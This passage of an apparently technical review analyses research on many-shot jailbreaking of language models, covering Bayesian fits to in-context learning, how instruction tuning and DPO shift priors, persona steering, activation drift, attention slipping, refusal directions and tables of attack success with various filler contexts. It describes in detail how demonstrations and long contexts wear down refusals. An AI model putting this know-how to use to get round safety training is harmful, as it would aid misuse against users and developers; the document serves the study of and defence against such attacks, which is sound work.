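π is the network in training and π_ref is the original network, as in the RLHF objective. β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The value depends only on the difference between the two terms, so training can improve it while making both texts less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected text falls faster.

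DPO reduced knowledge of all five generators, including the favoured one, and Arora and colleagues conclude that it affected more of what the networks knew than supervised fine-tuning did. It also used less training data, at 0.1% to 10% of the same baseline amount of text. So in these networks, DPO, which is closer to RLHF, fits the idea of a changed prior less well than supervised fine-tuning does.

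Under the Bayesian law, lost knowledge accounts for much of the change after heavy training, but the parameters are least reliable there because the law fits less well. Arora and colleagues measure the error of a fit as the root mean squared error divided by the average probability. For the 16-layer network, this error grew from 0.029 at the smallest tabulated amount of supervised fine-tuning to 0.113 at the largest, and from 0.050 to 0.117 under DPO.

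### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

In a test on real text, Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They used three sets of personality questions (on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) and a new many-shot set of HarmBench requests with answers written by a model without safety training. On the HarmBench set, they measured only the probability of the stock opening words of a compliant answer.

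Instruction tuning lowered the prior of all four unsafe behaviours, but with enough demonstrations the posterior approached its maximum with or without the tuning. Arora and colleagues conclude that real instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

The fitted values in their appendix do not support the word "merely". The table below gives the efficiency k and the probability of the behaviour once the model has fully adopted the corresponding task. Each range for the personality sets covers a trait and its opposite, which the team fitted together.

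| Test set | k, base | k, instruct | Eventual probability, base | Eventual probability, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

Every parameter in the table changed by a large factor. On the personality questions, the instruct model has a lower k but eventually gives the demonstrated answer almost every time, while the base model levels off at around 60%. On HarmBench, both changes are reversed. The values of k alone do not show which version learns faster overall, because the evidence from one demonstration is k · log(p_H / p_S), and the appendix does not list p_S.

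The HarmBench ceiling is the most interesting number for safety. The eventual probability fell from 0.85 to 0.39 in the instruct version, which raised the power law's floor K from an NLL of 0.17 to 0.94. This is a real improvement, but a model that begins to comply 39% of the time is hardly safe. The rise in K might also be partly due to Meta's own training on many-shot prompts, which makes the instruct version an imperfect example of standard safety training.

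None of these values is very reliable, because the law fits the HarmBench curves poorly. Its error for the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.19 on HarmBench, against about 0.02 on the personality questions. For the six other instruct models tested, the HarmBench error ran from 0.35 to 1.21, so for the worst of them the typical error exceeded the average probability. The comparison supports the claim that instruction tuning lowers the prior and that demonstrations can overcome it, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing else changed.

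### Shifting the prior without training

Bigelow and colleagues tested the separate role of the supposed prior more directly, because they could change it at will with activation steering. For each persona, they took the average activation when the model's answer matched the persona and subtracted the average when it did not. They then added a multiple m of this difference to the activations at one layer while the model read a prompt. This pushes the model towards the persona if m is positive and away from it if m is negative.

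If steering changes only the prior, it should add a constant to the log odds however many demonstrations the prompt contains:

log posterior odds = a · m + b + γ · n^(1−α)

The constant a measures how strongly the model responds to steering. The other two terms are the prior and the discounted evidence, as before. In the earlier example, with α = 0.5, γ = log 2 and prior odds of one in a million, the persona needs about 400 demonstrations to become more likely than not. Steering that raises the prior odds to one in a thousand should reduce this to about 100.

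The team tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on five personas. Three were the dark personality traits that Arora and colleagues used, and the other two were moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions asking whether the model would make a certain statement. Prompts contained 0 to 128 demonstrations, and the team averaged the results over 100 random prompts for each combination of n and m.

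For each persona, they fitted the four constants to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 numbers of demonstrations and 29 steering strengths. Predictions for strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many demonstrations the persona needed to become the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. The same γ and α worked for every steering strength, so the prior and the evidence seem separable in this model.

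The result held up in several other tests:

| Test | Correlation on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, same personas | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B, same personas | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits that the model already tends to show | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment labels with their meanings swapped | 0.96 |

Llama 3.1 70B took on the personas after only a few examples, while the swapped labels required many more. The swapped-label test is a useful addition because it has three possible answers and involves no persona.

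The correlations are a weaker test of the formula than they appear. Bigelow and colleagues left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, so the formula mostly had to interpolate between strengths it had been fitted to. They never fitted it to short prompts and tested it on longer ones, the prediction that matters most for many-shot jailbreaking. They also report no comparison with an alternative formula, and many S-shaped curves would correlate well with data that rise from near 0 to near 1.

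Steering is a limited substitute for changing the prior. Strong steering disrupted the models' behaviour and pushed their answers towards 50%, even after many demonstrations. Steering worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

The larger gap is that Bigelow and colleagues tested only finished instruct models. They showed that a change to the activations can act like a lower prior, but they did not show that safety training causes such a change. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) build a similar two-mode model for systems that also accept images, and they also assume that safety training lowers the harmful prior.

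Yes-or-no questions are also very different from harmful instructions. Both answers are single tokens that the model can always give, and neither is a refusal. A harmful instruction calls for a long answer, which the model may begin and then abandon, and a refusal can take many forms. The team also chose personas that models adopt within 128 demonstrations, so that the whole curve would be visible. Behaviours that take more demonstrations to elicit might follow a different curve.

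### Other curves that fit as well

A good fit supports the Bayesian theory only if other theories' curves fit worse. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with the plain and bounded power laws and with a curve unconnected to Bayes' rule, a logistic in the logarithm of n. They also tried a more flexible version of their law. The main version assumes that a task gives the same probability to examples from every other task, while the flexible one fits each of these probabilities separately.

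The table gives the average errors. The errors for networks after fine-tuning and DPO, and for real models, come from fitting each curve to all of its points.

| Law | Parameters for five tasks | Pretrained networks, all points | Pretrained networks, predicted from first 5% | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Seven instruct models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15 | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.0695 | 0.0847 | 0.1675 |
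| Bounded power | 20 | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.0687 | 0.0839 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 20 | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.0684 | 0.0834 | 0.1599 |
| Bayesian | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.0704 | 0.0852 | 0.1628 |
| Bayesian, freer version | 31 | 0.0269 | 0.1820 | 0.0679 | 0.0838 | – |

When fitted to all the points, the laws are nearly indistinguishable, though the main Bayesian version fits the artificial data slightly worse than the others. On the real models, the logistic curve fits significantly better than the Bayesian law. The Bayesian law has a slightly lower average error than the bounded power law on these models, but the bounded law would have the lower average without one curve, Gemma 7B on HarmBench.

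The Bayesian law does best at predicting the rest of a curve from the first 5%. Good prediction from little data is a better sign of a correct theory than a close fit, because a flexible curve can fit almost anything. The freer version has some of the closest fits but by far the worst predictions.

But the Bayesian law's advantage fades quickly as more of the curve becomes available. Given the first 10%, the plain power law predicted better in the three deepest networks. Given the first half, the Bayesian law was the least accurate of the four main laws in every network except the smallest. A correct theory should not become less accurate than the alternatives as the data improve. The early advantage may reflect the law's built-in limits, which keep its predictions between 0 and 1 and prevent implausible extrapolations.

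These results explain why Arora and colleagues say only that Bayesian learning is compatible with how language models behave. The fitted priors call for the same caution. Because the Bayesian law fits no better than its rivals, its priors are a convenient description and should not be read as measurements of something inside the model.

### The dispute over Bayesian learning

Other researchers have tested directly whether models update by Bayes' rule, using simple data for which they can calculate the right answer. The strongest case against comes from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. Their test concerns data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. For such data, a Bayesian learner's forecasts must satisfy

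P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

for every k. This is called the martingale property. After 50 flips, the forecast for flip 51 must equal the forecast for flip 100. A language model reaches flip 100 by generating flips 51 to 99 itself, and its own inventions contain no new information about the coin. If its average forecast drifts as it generates them, it is not a consistent Bayesian learner.

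Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they had to generate 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when they had to generate 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in words. In another test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with additional data than a Bayesian learner's would.

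Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. For many-shot jailbreaking, the failures on long sequences are weaker evidence against a Bayesian explanation than they seem. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. But in a many-shot attack, the attacker writes all the demonstrations, so the model does not generate its own evidence. The failures on numbers and patient records are harder to dismiss because they occurred over fairly short sequences. Falck and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their small synthetic data sets differ from ordinary language tasks.

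Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models cannot be exact Bayesian learners, because reordering the same examples often changes their predictions. They measured how far models fall short when predicting flips of a biased coin. After 256 flips, the predictions of Qwen 2.5 7B were about 0.02 bits per flip worse than a Bayesian learner's, and those of the 14-billion-parameter version were about 0.01 bits worse, where a fair coin flip contains one bit of information. The researchers calculated these figures after mixing in a uniform guess with 1% weight to avoid extreme probabilities. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian learner's than to those of a learner that simply counts past frequencies, especially when there were few examples.

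The prior explanation requires only an approximately Bayesian learner, one that starts with a bias and accumulates evidence against it. Even perfectly Bayesian predictions of coin flips would not show which part of this process is changed by safety training.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, provide some evidence on that point because they compared base and instruct models. All their models began with a bias towards heads. The researchers then showed them 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time and the last 50 from one that landed heads 25% of the time. The models' estimates roughly followed a version of Bayes' rule that gives older flips less weight. In the best-fitting version, each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a discount between 0 and 1.

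Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating, which favours the prior explanation. They do not claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian. Their fitted discounts differ considerably between base and instruct versions. The memory columns show the total weight of all remembered flips for each discount, calculated as 1 / (1 − discount).

| Model | Discount, base | Discount, instruct | Memory in flips, base | Memory in flips, instruct |
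|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 3.2 | 11.2 |

Instruction tuning therefore seems to change how models use evidence as well as their priors, and in no consistent direction. Falck and colleagues similarly suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the older GPT-3. Both results count against the strict claim that training changes only the prior, although three pairs of small models is a small sample and coin flips do not involve refusals.

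The discounts cannot apply unchanged to many-shot jailbreaking. With a memory of 1.9 flips, a thousand demonstrations would provide less evidence than two undiscounted ones, and an attack would stop improving almost immediately. Measured attacks keep improving over dozens or hundreds of demonstrations. The coin experiment may exaggerate forgetting because the coin changes halfway through, after which ignoring the older flips improves predictions. A many-shot prompt is consistent throughout, so ignoring its older demonstrations has no such benefit.

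## Evidence from inside the network

The measured curves and fitted priors describe a model's behavior. Researchers who have the weights can also record its activations. If demonstrations overcome refusal through the same internal mechanism before and after safety training, that mechanism might explain why the exponent hardly changes.

Most of the internal evidence is correlational. Researchers add demonstrations, watch some quantity in the network change, and note that the model also complies more often. To show that the internal change causes the compliance, they would have to change that quantity directly while keeping the prompt the same.

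### The drift of a harmful request

Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct one harmful request, preceded by 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model starts its answer.

To display these activations they used principal component analysis (PCA). This method takes a set of vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation. Chen and colleagues computed the two directions, u₁ and u₂, from a balanced set of harmful and benign prompts, each given to the model alone. An activation h then has the coordinates

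(u₁ · (h − m), u₂ · (h − m))

where m is the average activation of the set. Harmfulness is the main difference between the prompts in such a set, so the two groups come out well apart on the plot.

With one demonstration, the request's activations stayed among those of the harmful prompts, which the models refuse. They moved closer to those of the benign prompts as the number of demonstrations rose to 2, 4 and 8, and at 16 they formed a separate cluster entirely on the benign side. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that each demonstration adds a small push in a consistent direction.

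The orderly movement in two separately trained models is unlikely to be an accident. But the plot shows only two dimensions of a vector that has several thousand. Suppose the harmful and benign groups are 10 units apart on the plot. A request could appear exactly at the benign centre and still be 50 units away from it in an omitted direction. The plot would show it as benign even though it resembled neither group.

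The prompts used to compute the axes also had no demonstrations before them, so some of the drift might come from context length alone. Chen and colleagues do not report a comparison with equally long runs of harmless answers or refusals, which would show how much of the drift depends on harmful content.

A third problem is that a single axis from harmful to benign mixes recognising harm with deciding to refuse, which may be separate processes. *HARC* (2026) reports different directions for the two and compares three jailbreaks that each disguise a single request. While the model read the prompt, one attack suppressed the refusal direction and left harmfulness intact. Another pushed harmfulness below zero while refusal was active, and the third suppressed both, which placed its prompts close to benign ones. For the first two attacks, both signals came back strongly once the model was writing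 its answer. The two directions merged at some layers, so a plot can look different depending on the layer. *HARC* did not apply this analysis to many-shot prompts, so it remains unclear whether the model stopped representing the request in Chen and colleagues' plots as harmful or only stopped refusing it.

A position on the benign side of the plot does not seem to be enough for compliance. At 32 demonstrations, twice as many as in the longest plotted prompt, Qwen gave harmful answers to 22% of requests in one of Chen and colleagues' tests and to 39.5% in another. Most requests therefore still failed at a length where the plotted request should have been well inside the benign region, although that request may have been easy to jailbreak.

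Chen and colleagues did not move the activation back to see whether refusal returned. The steering experiments by Bigelow and colleagues show that changing an activation can change how a model answers yes-or-no questions, so the drift plausibly plays a causal role. A direct test would copy the activation from a run with 16 demonstrations into a run with none, and vice versa. Chen and colleagues also tested two instruct models without their base versions, so the plots cannot show whether safety training changed the size of each step or only the starting point.

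Anil and colleagues found an earlier, less dramatic kind of drift while investigating why replacing the user and assistant tags shifted the NLL curve without changing its slope. They averaged the difference between activations at the two tags over 1,000 ordinary conversations to get a vector pointing from user to assistant. In other conversations, they replaced the tags with unrelated words like "banana" and "orange" and measured how closely the activations at these words aligned with the vector. Within the first few exchanges, the activations came to match the correct roles, even when the conversation opened with the assistant and the model initially assigned the roles the wrong way round.

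This measurement is also correlational and comes from ordinary dialogues, but it could sensibly explain the tag results. If a model needs only a few exchanges to identify who is speaking, strange tags change the start of the curve and have little effect on the rest of it.

### Demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues explain the drift by arguing that a model given N harmful demonstrations in its prompt behaves as if it had been briefly fine-tuned on them, even though its weights do not change. The same idea motivates their defence, which adds one example of a refusal to the prompt.

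The mathematical part comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. A layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part collects information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each position separately, beginning by multiplying the attention output by a matrix of weights W. Write A(x) for the attention output at the request x alone and A(C, x) for the output when a context C comes first. Dherin and colleagues asked what change to W would let the model drop the context and still compute the same result. The smallest such change is

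ΔW = (W · δA) · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖², with δA = A(C, x) − A(x)

Multiplying W + ΔW by A(x) gives W · A(x) + W · δA, because A(x)ᵀ · A(x) cancels the denominator in ΔW. This sum equals W · A(C, x), which the layer computes when the context is present.

Chen and colleagues use a version that absorbs the context one token at a time:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + (Wᵢ₋₁ · ΔA(cᵢ)) · A(cᵢ₊₁, …, cₙ, x)ᵀ / ‖A(cᵢ₊₁, …, cₙ, x)‖²

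Here cᵢ is the i-th token of the context, and ΔA(cᵢ) is the difference it makes to the attention output. After the last step, applying the weights Wₙ to the request alone reproduces the effect of the whole prompt. Real layers also have connections that carry their input past the attention and the MLP, so the equivalent change also includes an added vector, which Dherin and colleagues compare to a steering vector.

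The identity is exact, but it holds for any context and any weights, including those of an untrained network. A prompt full of refusals or random words also has an equivalent weight update, so the identity alone is not evidence that harmful demonstrations act like training on harmful data. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient-descent version is an algebraic consequence of the updates adding up, and one can write any series of additive changes as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. The required weight change also depends on the request, so no single fine-tuned model reproduces the effect of the context exactly for every request.

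They have two better arguments that the updates amount to learning. They prove that, for a simplified layer with linear attention and specially chosen weights, reading a list of examples is the same as one step of gradient descent on those examples. They also trained a transformer to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt, then compared the implicit updates with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. Both reduced the error in similar ways, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions. Neither result involves a language model, so neither covers a model trained to refuse requests.

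### Whether the formula predicts a growing drift

To get from weights to activations, Chen and colleagues imagine one small fine-tuning step on the demonstrations and work out how far it would move the request's activation Z(x):

ΔZ ≈ −(η / N) · Σᵢ ∇Z(x) · ∇L(demonstration i)

L is the NLL of a demonstration's harmful answer, η is the step size, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The approximation is first-order, so it keeps only the part of the change proportional to η and is reliable only when η is small.

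This equation describes what fine-tuning would do. Chen and colleagues define the activation after reading the context as the activation after a fine-tuning step, then expand that definition. They therefore assume the equivalence they want to prove.

Dividing by N creates a more specific problem, because it turns the sum into an average. If all the demonstrations come from the same source, the average gradient is about the same for 16 demonstrations as for one. With η fixed, adding demonstrations makes the displacement less noisy but no larger on average. The formula then predicts that the clusters will tighten but stay in place, while in the plots they move.

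One fix is to let η grow in proportion to N, which turns the average back into a sum like the one in Chen and colleagues' equation for explicit fine-tuning. But the total step then grows with every demonstration, so a first-order approximation becomes less reliable at the large values of N where the attack is strong.

A more natural repair uses the fact that a head's shares of attention across the prompt always add up to 1. If the rest of the prompt attracts as much attention as c demonstrations would, N demonstrations together receive a share of N / (N + c). The table compares the displacement under each assumption, taking one demonstration as the unit and setting c to 4 for illustration.

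| Demonstrations | Average, η fixed | Sum | Attention share, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 4.0 |

The last two columns both put the clusters in the observed order, so the order does not distinguish between them. The distance each added demonstration moved the request could, but Chen and colleagues do not report it. The experiment by Dherin and colleagues favours steps that shrink. In their transformer, the change in the implicit weights from each new example decayed smoothly towards zero as the context grew.

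If demonstrations act like fine-tuning, we can also predict the shape of the NLL curve, as a small example shows. Suppose a single score z determines the probability of a harmful answer, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and each demonstration acts as one step of gradient descent on z with step size η. Each step raises z by η · (1 − P). While harmful answers are rare, 1 − P is close to 1, so each demonstration raises z by nearly η, however low safety training has pushed z. The NLL is then about −z and falls by about η with each demonstration.

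In this example, safety training delays the attack without weakening any single demonstration. That fits the general finding, but the example has the same flaw as the simplest version of the prior explanation, because training adds a constant to the early part of the curve instead of raising C. The steps shrink only after the harmful answer has become likely, and the NLL then falls roughly as 1/(ηn), a power law with an exponent of 1 whatever the starting score. So the fine-tuning picture produces an exponent that safety training cannot change, but only in the part of the curve where the attack has already worked.

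A direct test would fine-tune a model on N demonstrations and compare the shift in its activations with the shift when it reads the same demonstrations in its prompt. Chen and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They acknowledge that their approximation leaves out architectural details and differences in how developers align their models. The second omission matters most here because an explanation of the unchanged exponent has to specify what safety training leaves unchanged in the update.

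### Induction heads and the power law

Anil and colleagues base the simplified network behind their power law on the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text and "Marie" appears again later, the head finds the token that followed the first "Marie" and raises the probability of "Curie". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the identity of the token before it.

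Demonstrations of harmful answers do not repeat word for word, so copying tokens is not enough. Anil and colleagues instead use the looser design described earlier, in which one head averages over the demonstrations with equal weight. This design simplifies earlier findings from prompts of about ten demonstrations. For example, a prompt might pair banana with yellow, grass with green and blood with red, then end with sky. The early layers gather the information in each pair at its last token, and the head averages over these tokens.

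They obtain a power law from this model in two ways. The first, the averaging mechanism, comes from random variation among the demonstrations. If demonstration i contributes the vector vᵢ, the head's output is

h = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Call the long-run average v and the covariance of the vectors S. Let f(h) be the probability that the attack succeeds, and expand it around v. The first-order term averages to zero, because h is as likely to miss v in one direction as in the opposite one. The next term remains, which gives

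average of f(h) ≈ f(v) + tr(H · S) / (2n)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The last term gives the 1/n gap, and hence the exponent of 1. Anil and colleagues leave out the 2, which doesn't change the exponent.

The averaging mechanism produces the shape of a power law, but whether the attack's success rises or falls as n grows depends on the details of the later layers. Success rises towards its limit if tr(H · S) is negative and falls if it is positive.

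The second route does provide a direction. Every prompt begins with a special token that marks the start of the text, and heads usually give it some attention. Suppose its score before the softmax is lower than that of each demonstration by δ, and write c for e^(−δ). The head's output, ignoring the variation among demonstrations, is then

h = (c · v_start + n · v) / (n + c)

The output's distance from v is proportional to c / (n + c), or (1 + n/c)^(−1). This is the bounded power law that Anil and colleagues fit elsewhere in the same paper, with α = 1 and n_c = c. As demonstrations accumulate, the start token's influence shrinks and the output approaches whatever the demonstrations jointly represent.

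In the start-token mechanism, safety training might reduce the head's attention to harmful demonstrations, which would raise c. If c rose from 4 to 40, the attacker would need ten times as many demonstrations to reach the same point, but the exponent α would still be 1. Training might instead change how the later layers respond to v, so that the model refused even when the prompt was made up almost entirely of harmful answers. This would raise the floor K in the fitted formula. Neither effect would change α, which comes from the arithmetic of sharing attention.

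Both derivations apply only over a limited range. Anil and colleagues convert success probability into NLL by using the fact that small changes in the two are proportional. This works only when the NLL is within a small fraction of 1 of its limit. On their insults set, the NLL falls from 120 to 100, which makes the answer about 485 million times more likely, far too large a change for this conversion. Applying the expansion directly to the NLL avoids the conversion, but the result still applies only to prompts long enough to bring h close to v. The published curves are fitted from the first few demonstrations onwards, so the derivations do not cover much of the range they are meant to explain.

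Like the averaging mechanism, the start-token mechanism allows only an exponent of 1, so neither mechanism can explain the higher exponents of larger Claude models. To test the two mechanisms, researchers would have to find the attention heads that collect information from harmful demonstrations, check that these heads attend evenly to the demonstrations, disable the heads, and measure α again. Dai and Patel cite 2024 work in which Halawi and others linked the influence of false demonstrations to late layers and to "false induction heads" that copy misleading context. That finding is a better lead than a matching curve, but it does not show how disabling such heads would affect the exponent before and after safety training.

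### Attention that moves away from the request

If demonstrations take up more of a head's attention, less is left for the harmful request. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured this loss in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For each head, they added up the attention the request received as the model produced the first token of its answer, then divided this total by the attention the same request received when it stood alone. A value of 0.3 means the request kept 30% of its original share.

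The many-shot prompts each contained eight demonstrations, because longer prompts exceeded the hardware's memory. The experiment kept that number fixed and replaced a random 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% or 0% of the context with the letter "x", using 100 harmful requests. As more of the demonstrations became readable, attention to the request fell and the attack success rate rose.

The masking is a useful control because it changes the prompt's content far more than its length. But it cannot separate the effect of harmful content from that of readable text in general. Eight harmless answers would probably also draw more attention than a string of identical letters. Because attention shares must add up to 1, any text the model attends to reduces the request's share.

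The content of the text in front of a request seems to matter, as well as how much attention it takes. Dai and Patel found that adding harmless demonstrations to a fixed number of harmful ones made two of their four finished models comply less often. If loss of attention were the whole mechanism, any readable text should help the attacker. Kim and colleagues did find harmless examples effective against Llama models, though mostly in combination with an instruction to play a secret role.

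Hu and colleagues also made attention more concentrated, and attacks succeeded less often. But they report this result for four attack types pooled together, without separating the many-shot prompts. They suggest that attention may either return to the request or settle so firmly on the surrounding text that the model loses track of what was requested. Either could reduce successful attacks, so the intervention does not establish that demonstrations work by drawing attention away from the request.

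Despite these gaps, the idea suggests why safety training might leave the exponent unchanged. Refusal may depend on how much attention the request receives. If each of n demonstrations draws as much attention as the request, the request's share falls roughly as 1/n for large n. Safety training could strengthen the refusal signal for a given amount of attention, but the signal would still shrink at the same rate. Testing this would require many more than eight demonstrations and a comparison of base and instruct versions of the same model.

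### Refusal as a thin layer

Another possible explanation is that safety training adds a shallow tendency to refuse but leaves the model's underlying abilities unchanged, including its ability to learn from a prompt. Demonstrations would then have to overcome only that tendency.

Three studies from 2024 made this view popular. Arditi and others found that refusal in open chat models depends largely on one direction in activation space. Removing it stopped the models refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Lee and others studied DPO training that made GPT-2 less toxic, and found that the vectors promoting toxic words were still in the network. The trained model avoided activating them, but amplifying them brought the toxic behaviour back. Qi and others compared safety-trained models with their base versions and found that their predictions differed mainly over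 the first few tokens of an answer.

The first two are interventions and show that a small internal change can undo a trained behaviour in those models. The comparison by Qi and others shows where in the answer training has its effect, but not where in the network. Refusal can still be fragile in recent models. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), writing for the research organisation FAR.AI, report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses nearly all direct requests for help with serious attacks, but that its safeguards are easy to bypass.

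A thin layer would explain why demonstrations can bring back harmful behaviour, since training never removed it. It would not by itself explain the exponent, which describes how fast further demonstrations weaken the layer, or why more training should leave that rate the same.

If training mainly affects the opening of an answer, the NLL should rise on the first few tokens, and the rest should be almost as likely as before. The insults curves from reinforcement learning may not fit this pattern. The scale of the plot allows a rise of 40 in the total NLL. If all of it fell on the first five tokens, the average rise would be 8 per token, making each about 3,000 times less likely. That is possible, but an insulting tone runs through the whole answer, so training against it would plausibly affect every sentence. Anil and colleagues published only totals for whole answers. Breaking the same data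 down by token, at each checkpoint, would show how much of the rise in C comes from the opening.

Model behaviour partly supports the view that refusal is separate from in-context learning. Dai and Patel gave every answer in their demonstrations a fixed opening phrase and checked whether the models copied it. Some models adopted the demonstrated format even while refusing, so they were still learning from the prompt. Others dropped everything they had picked up from the demonstrations as soon as they refused, so the idea of refusal as a layer that leaves in-context learning untouched poorly describes these models.

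More recent work also suggests that the layer is more complex than a single direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks activations into many features, each active on a narrower range of text, and finds different sets for harm and for refusal. The refusal features were much weaker when a disguised harmful request succeeded than when the same request was made plainly, but nearly as strong when the model refused the disguised version. Their strength therefore tracks the outcome closely, but this comparison alone doesn't show that they cause it, and it involves no demonstrations.

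Developers may also be able to make refusals harder to suppress. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that gives a model several refusal directions. The researchers tested the causal effect of each direction by intervening on the activations of Llama 3 8B, then measured how far three existing jailbreaks suppressed five of them. One jailbreak weakened all five directions by 10% to 15%. The others weakened the first two directions by 53% to 58%, but the remaining three by only 25% to 45%.

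Whether refusal lies along a single direction therefore depends on how developers train the model, and different training can spread it across more directions. All three attacks work on a single request. A long run of demonstrations might also suppress the five directions unevenly, or it might weaken them all together, since each demonstration is evidence about how the assistant answers in general. Measuring the five directions at 1, 16 and 256 demonstrations would distinguish these cases. If they all weakened at the same rate, the extra directions would raise the starting height of the NLL curve without changing its exponent.

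## Experiments that change what fills the context

In the explanations so far, demonstrations work because of what they contain. But refusal may instead weaken in any long context, and harmful demonstrations may be just one way of making the context long. This could also explain the unchanged exponent, because standard safety training mostly uses short dialogues. Such training might strengthen refusal at the start of a conversation without changing how fast refusal fades as the context grows.

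Researchers can test whether jailbreaks depend on the content of the context or its length by keeping the length fixed and changing the content. Harmless filler, such as essays or nonsense, should have little effect if models learn harmful behaviour from the demonstrations, but it should work about as well as harmful answers if only length matters.

### Changing the format and the topic

When Anil and colleagues changed the speaker tags in their prompts, the intercept of Claude 2.0's NLL curve moved but the exponent hardly did. The altered prompts may have worked slightly better than the originals because safety training had not covered such formats. Refusal may therefore depend partly on the familiar dialogue format, while the rate of learning from the demonstrations does not. Screening prompts for the usual tags would help a company little, because an attacker could use different tags and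 add demonstrations if necessary.

This experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of content, since it changed neither by much. The same team's experiment with topics is more useful here. For requests about deception, a varied set of demonstrations on other subjects worked, but demonstrations about discrimination alone failed. If length were enough, the discrimination prompts should also have worked, because they contained just as many demonstrations. They may have been somewhat shorter in tokens, but probably not by enough to explain a complete failure.

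Demonstrations of compliance on many subjects suggest that the assistant complies with anything, while discriminatory answers alone suggest something narrower. The result fits the idea that models learn from the content of demonstrations. In most of the other categories that Anil and colleagues tested, leaving out the target's own category made the attack less effective, although success still rose steadily with more demonstrations. A separate group within the team, using its own code and the public HarmBench requests, also found that varied demonstrations matter.

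### Filling the context with harmless text and nonsense

Kim and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 requests, after discarding any that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or GPT-4o answered when asked alone with a harmless instruction. Before each request, they filled the context with harmful questions and answers from public datasets, ordinary questions and answers, an equal mix of the two, a single repeated example, essays by the investor Paul Graham, or "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin-like text that designers use as a placeholder.

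The table gives the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 70B, in per cent. Every prompt began with an adversarial instruction to play a secret role. With that instruction and no filler, the rate was about 3%. Lengths are approximate.

| Filler | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 85 |
| Half harmful, half safe | 29 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 68 |
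| Safe questions and answers | 90 | 45 | 1 | 0 | 33 |
| One harmful example, repeated | 19 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 79 |
| One safe example, repeated | 52 | 68 | 32 | 21 | 85 |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 61 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Essays | 21 | 91 | 47 | 17 | 15 |
| Meaningless prose | 47 | 56 | 28 | 29 | 95 |

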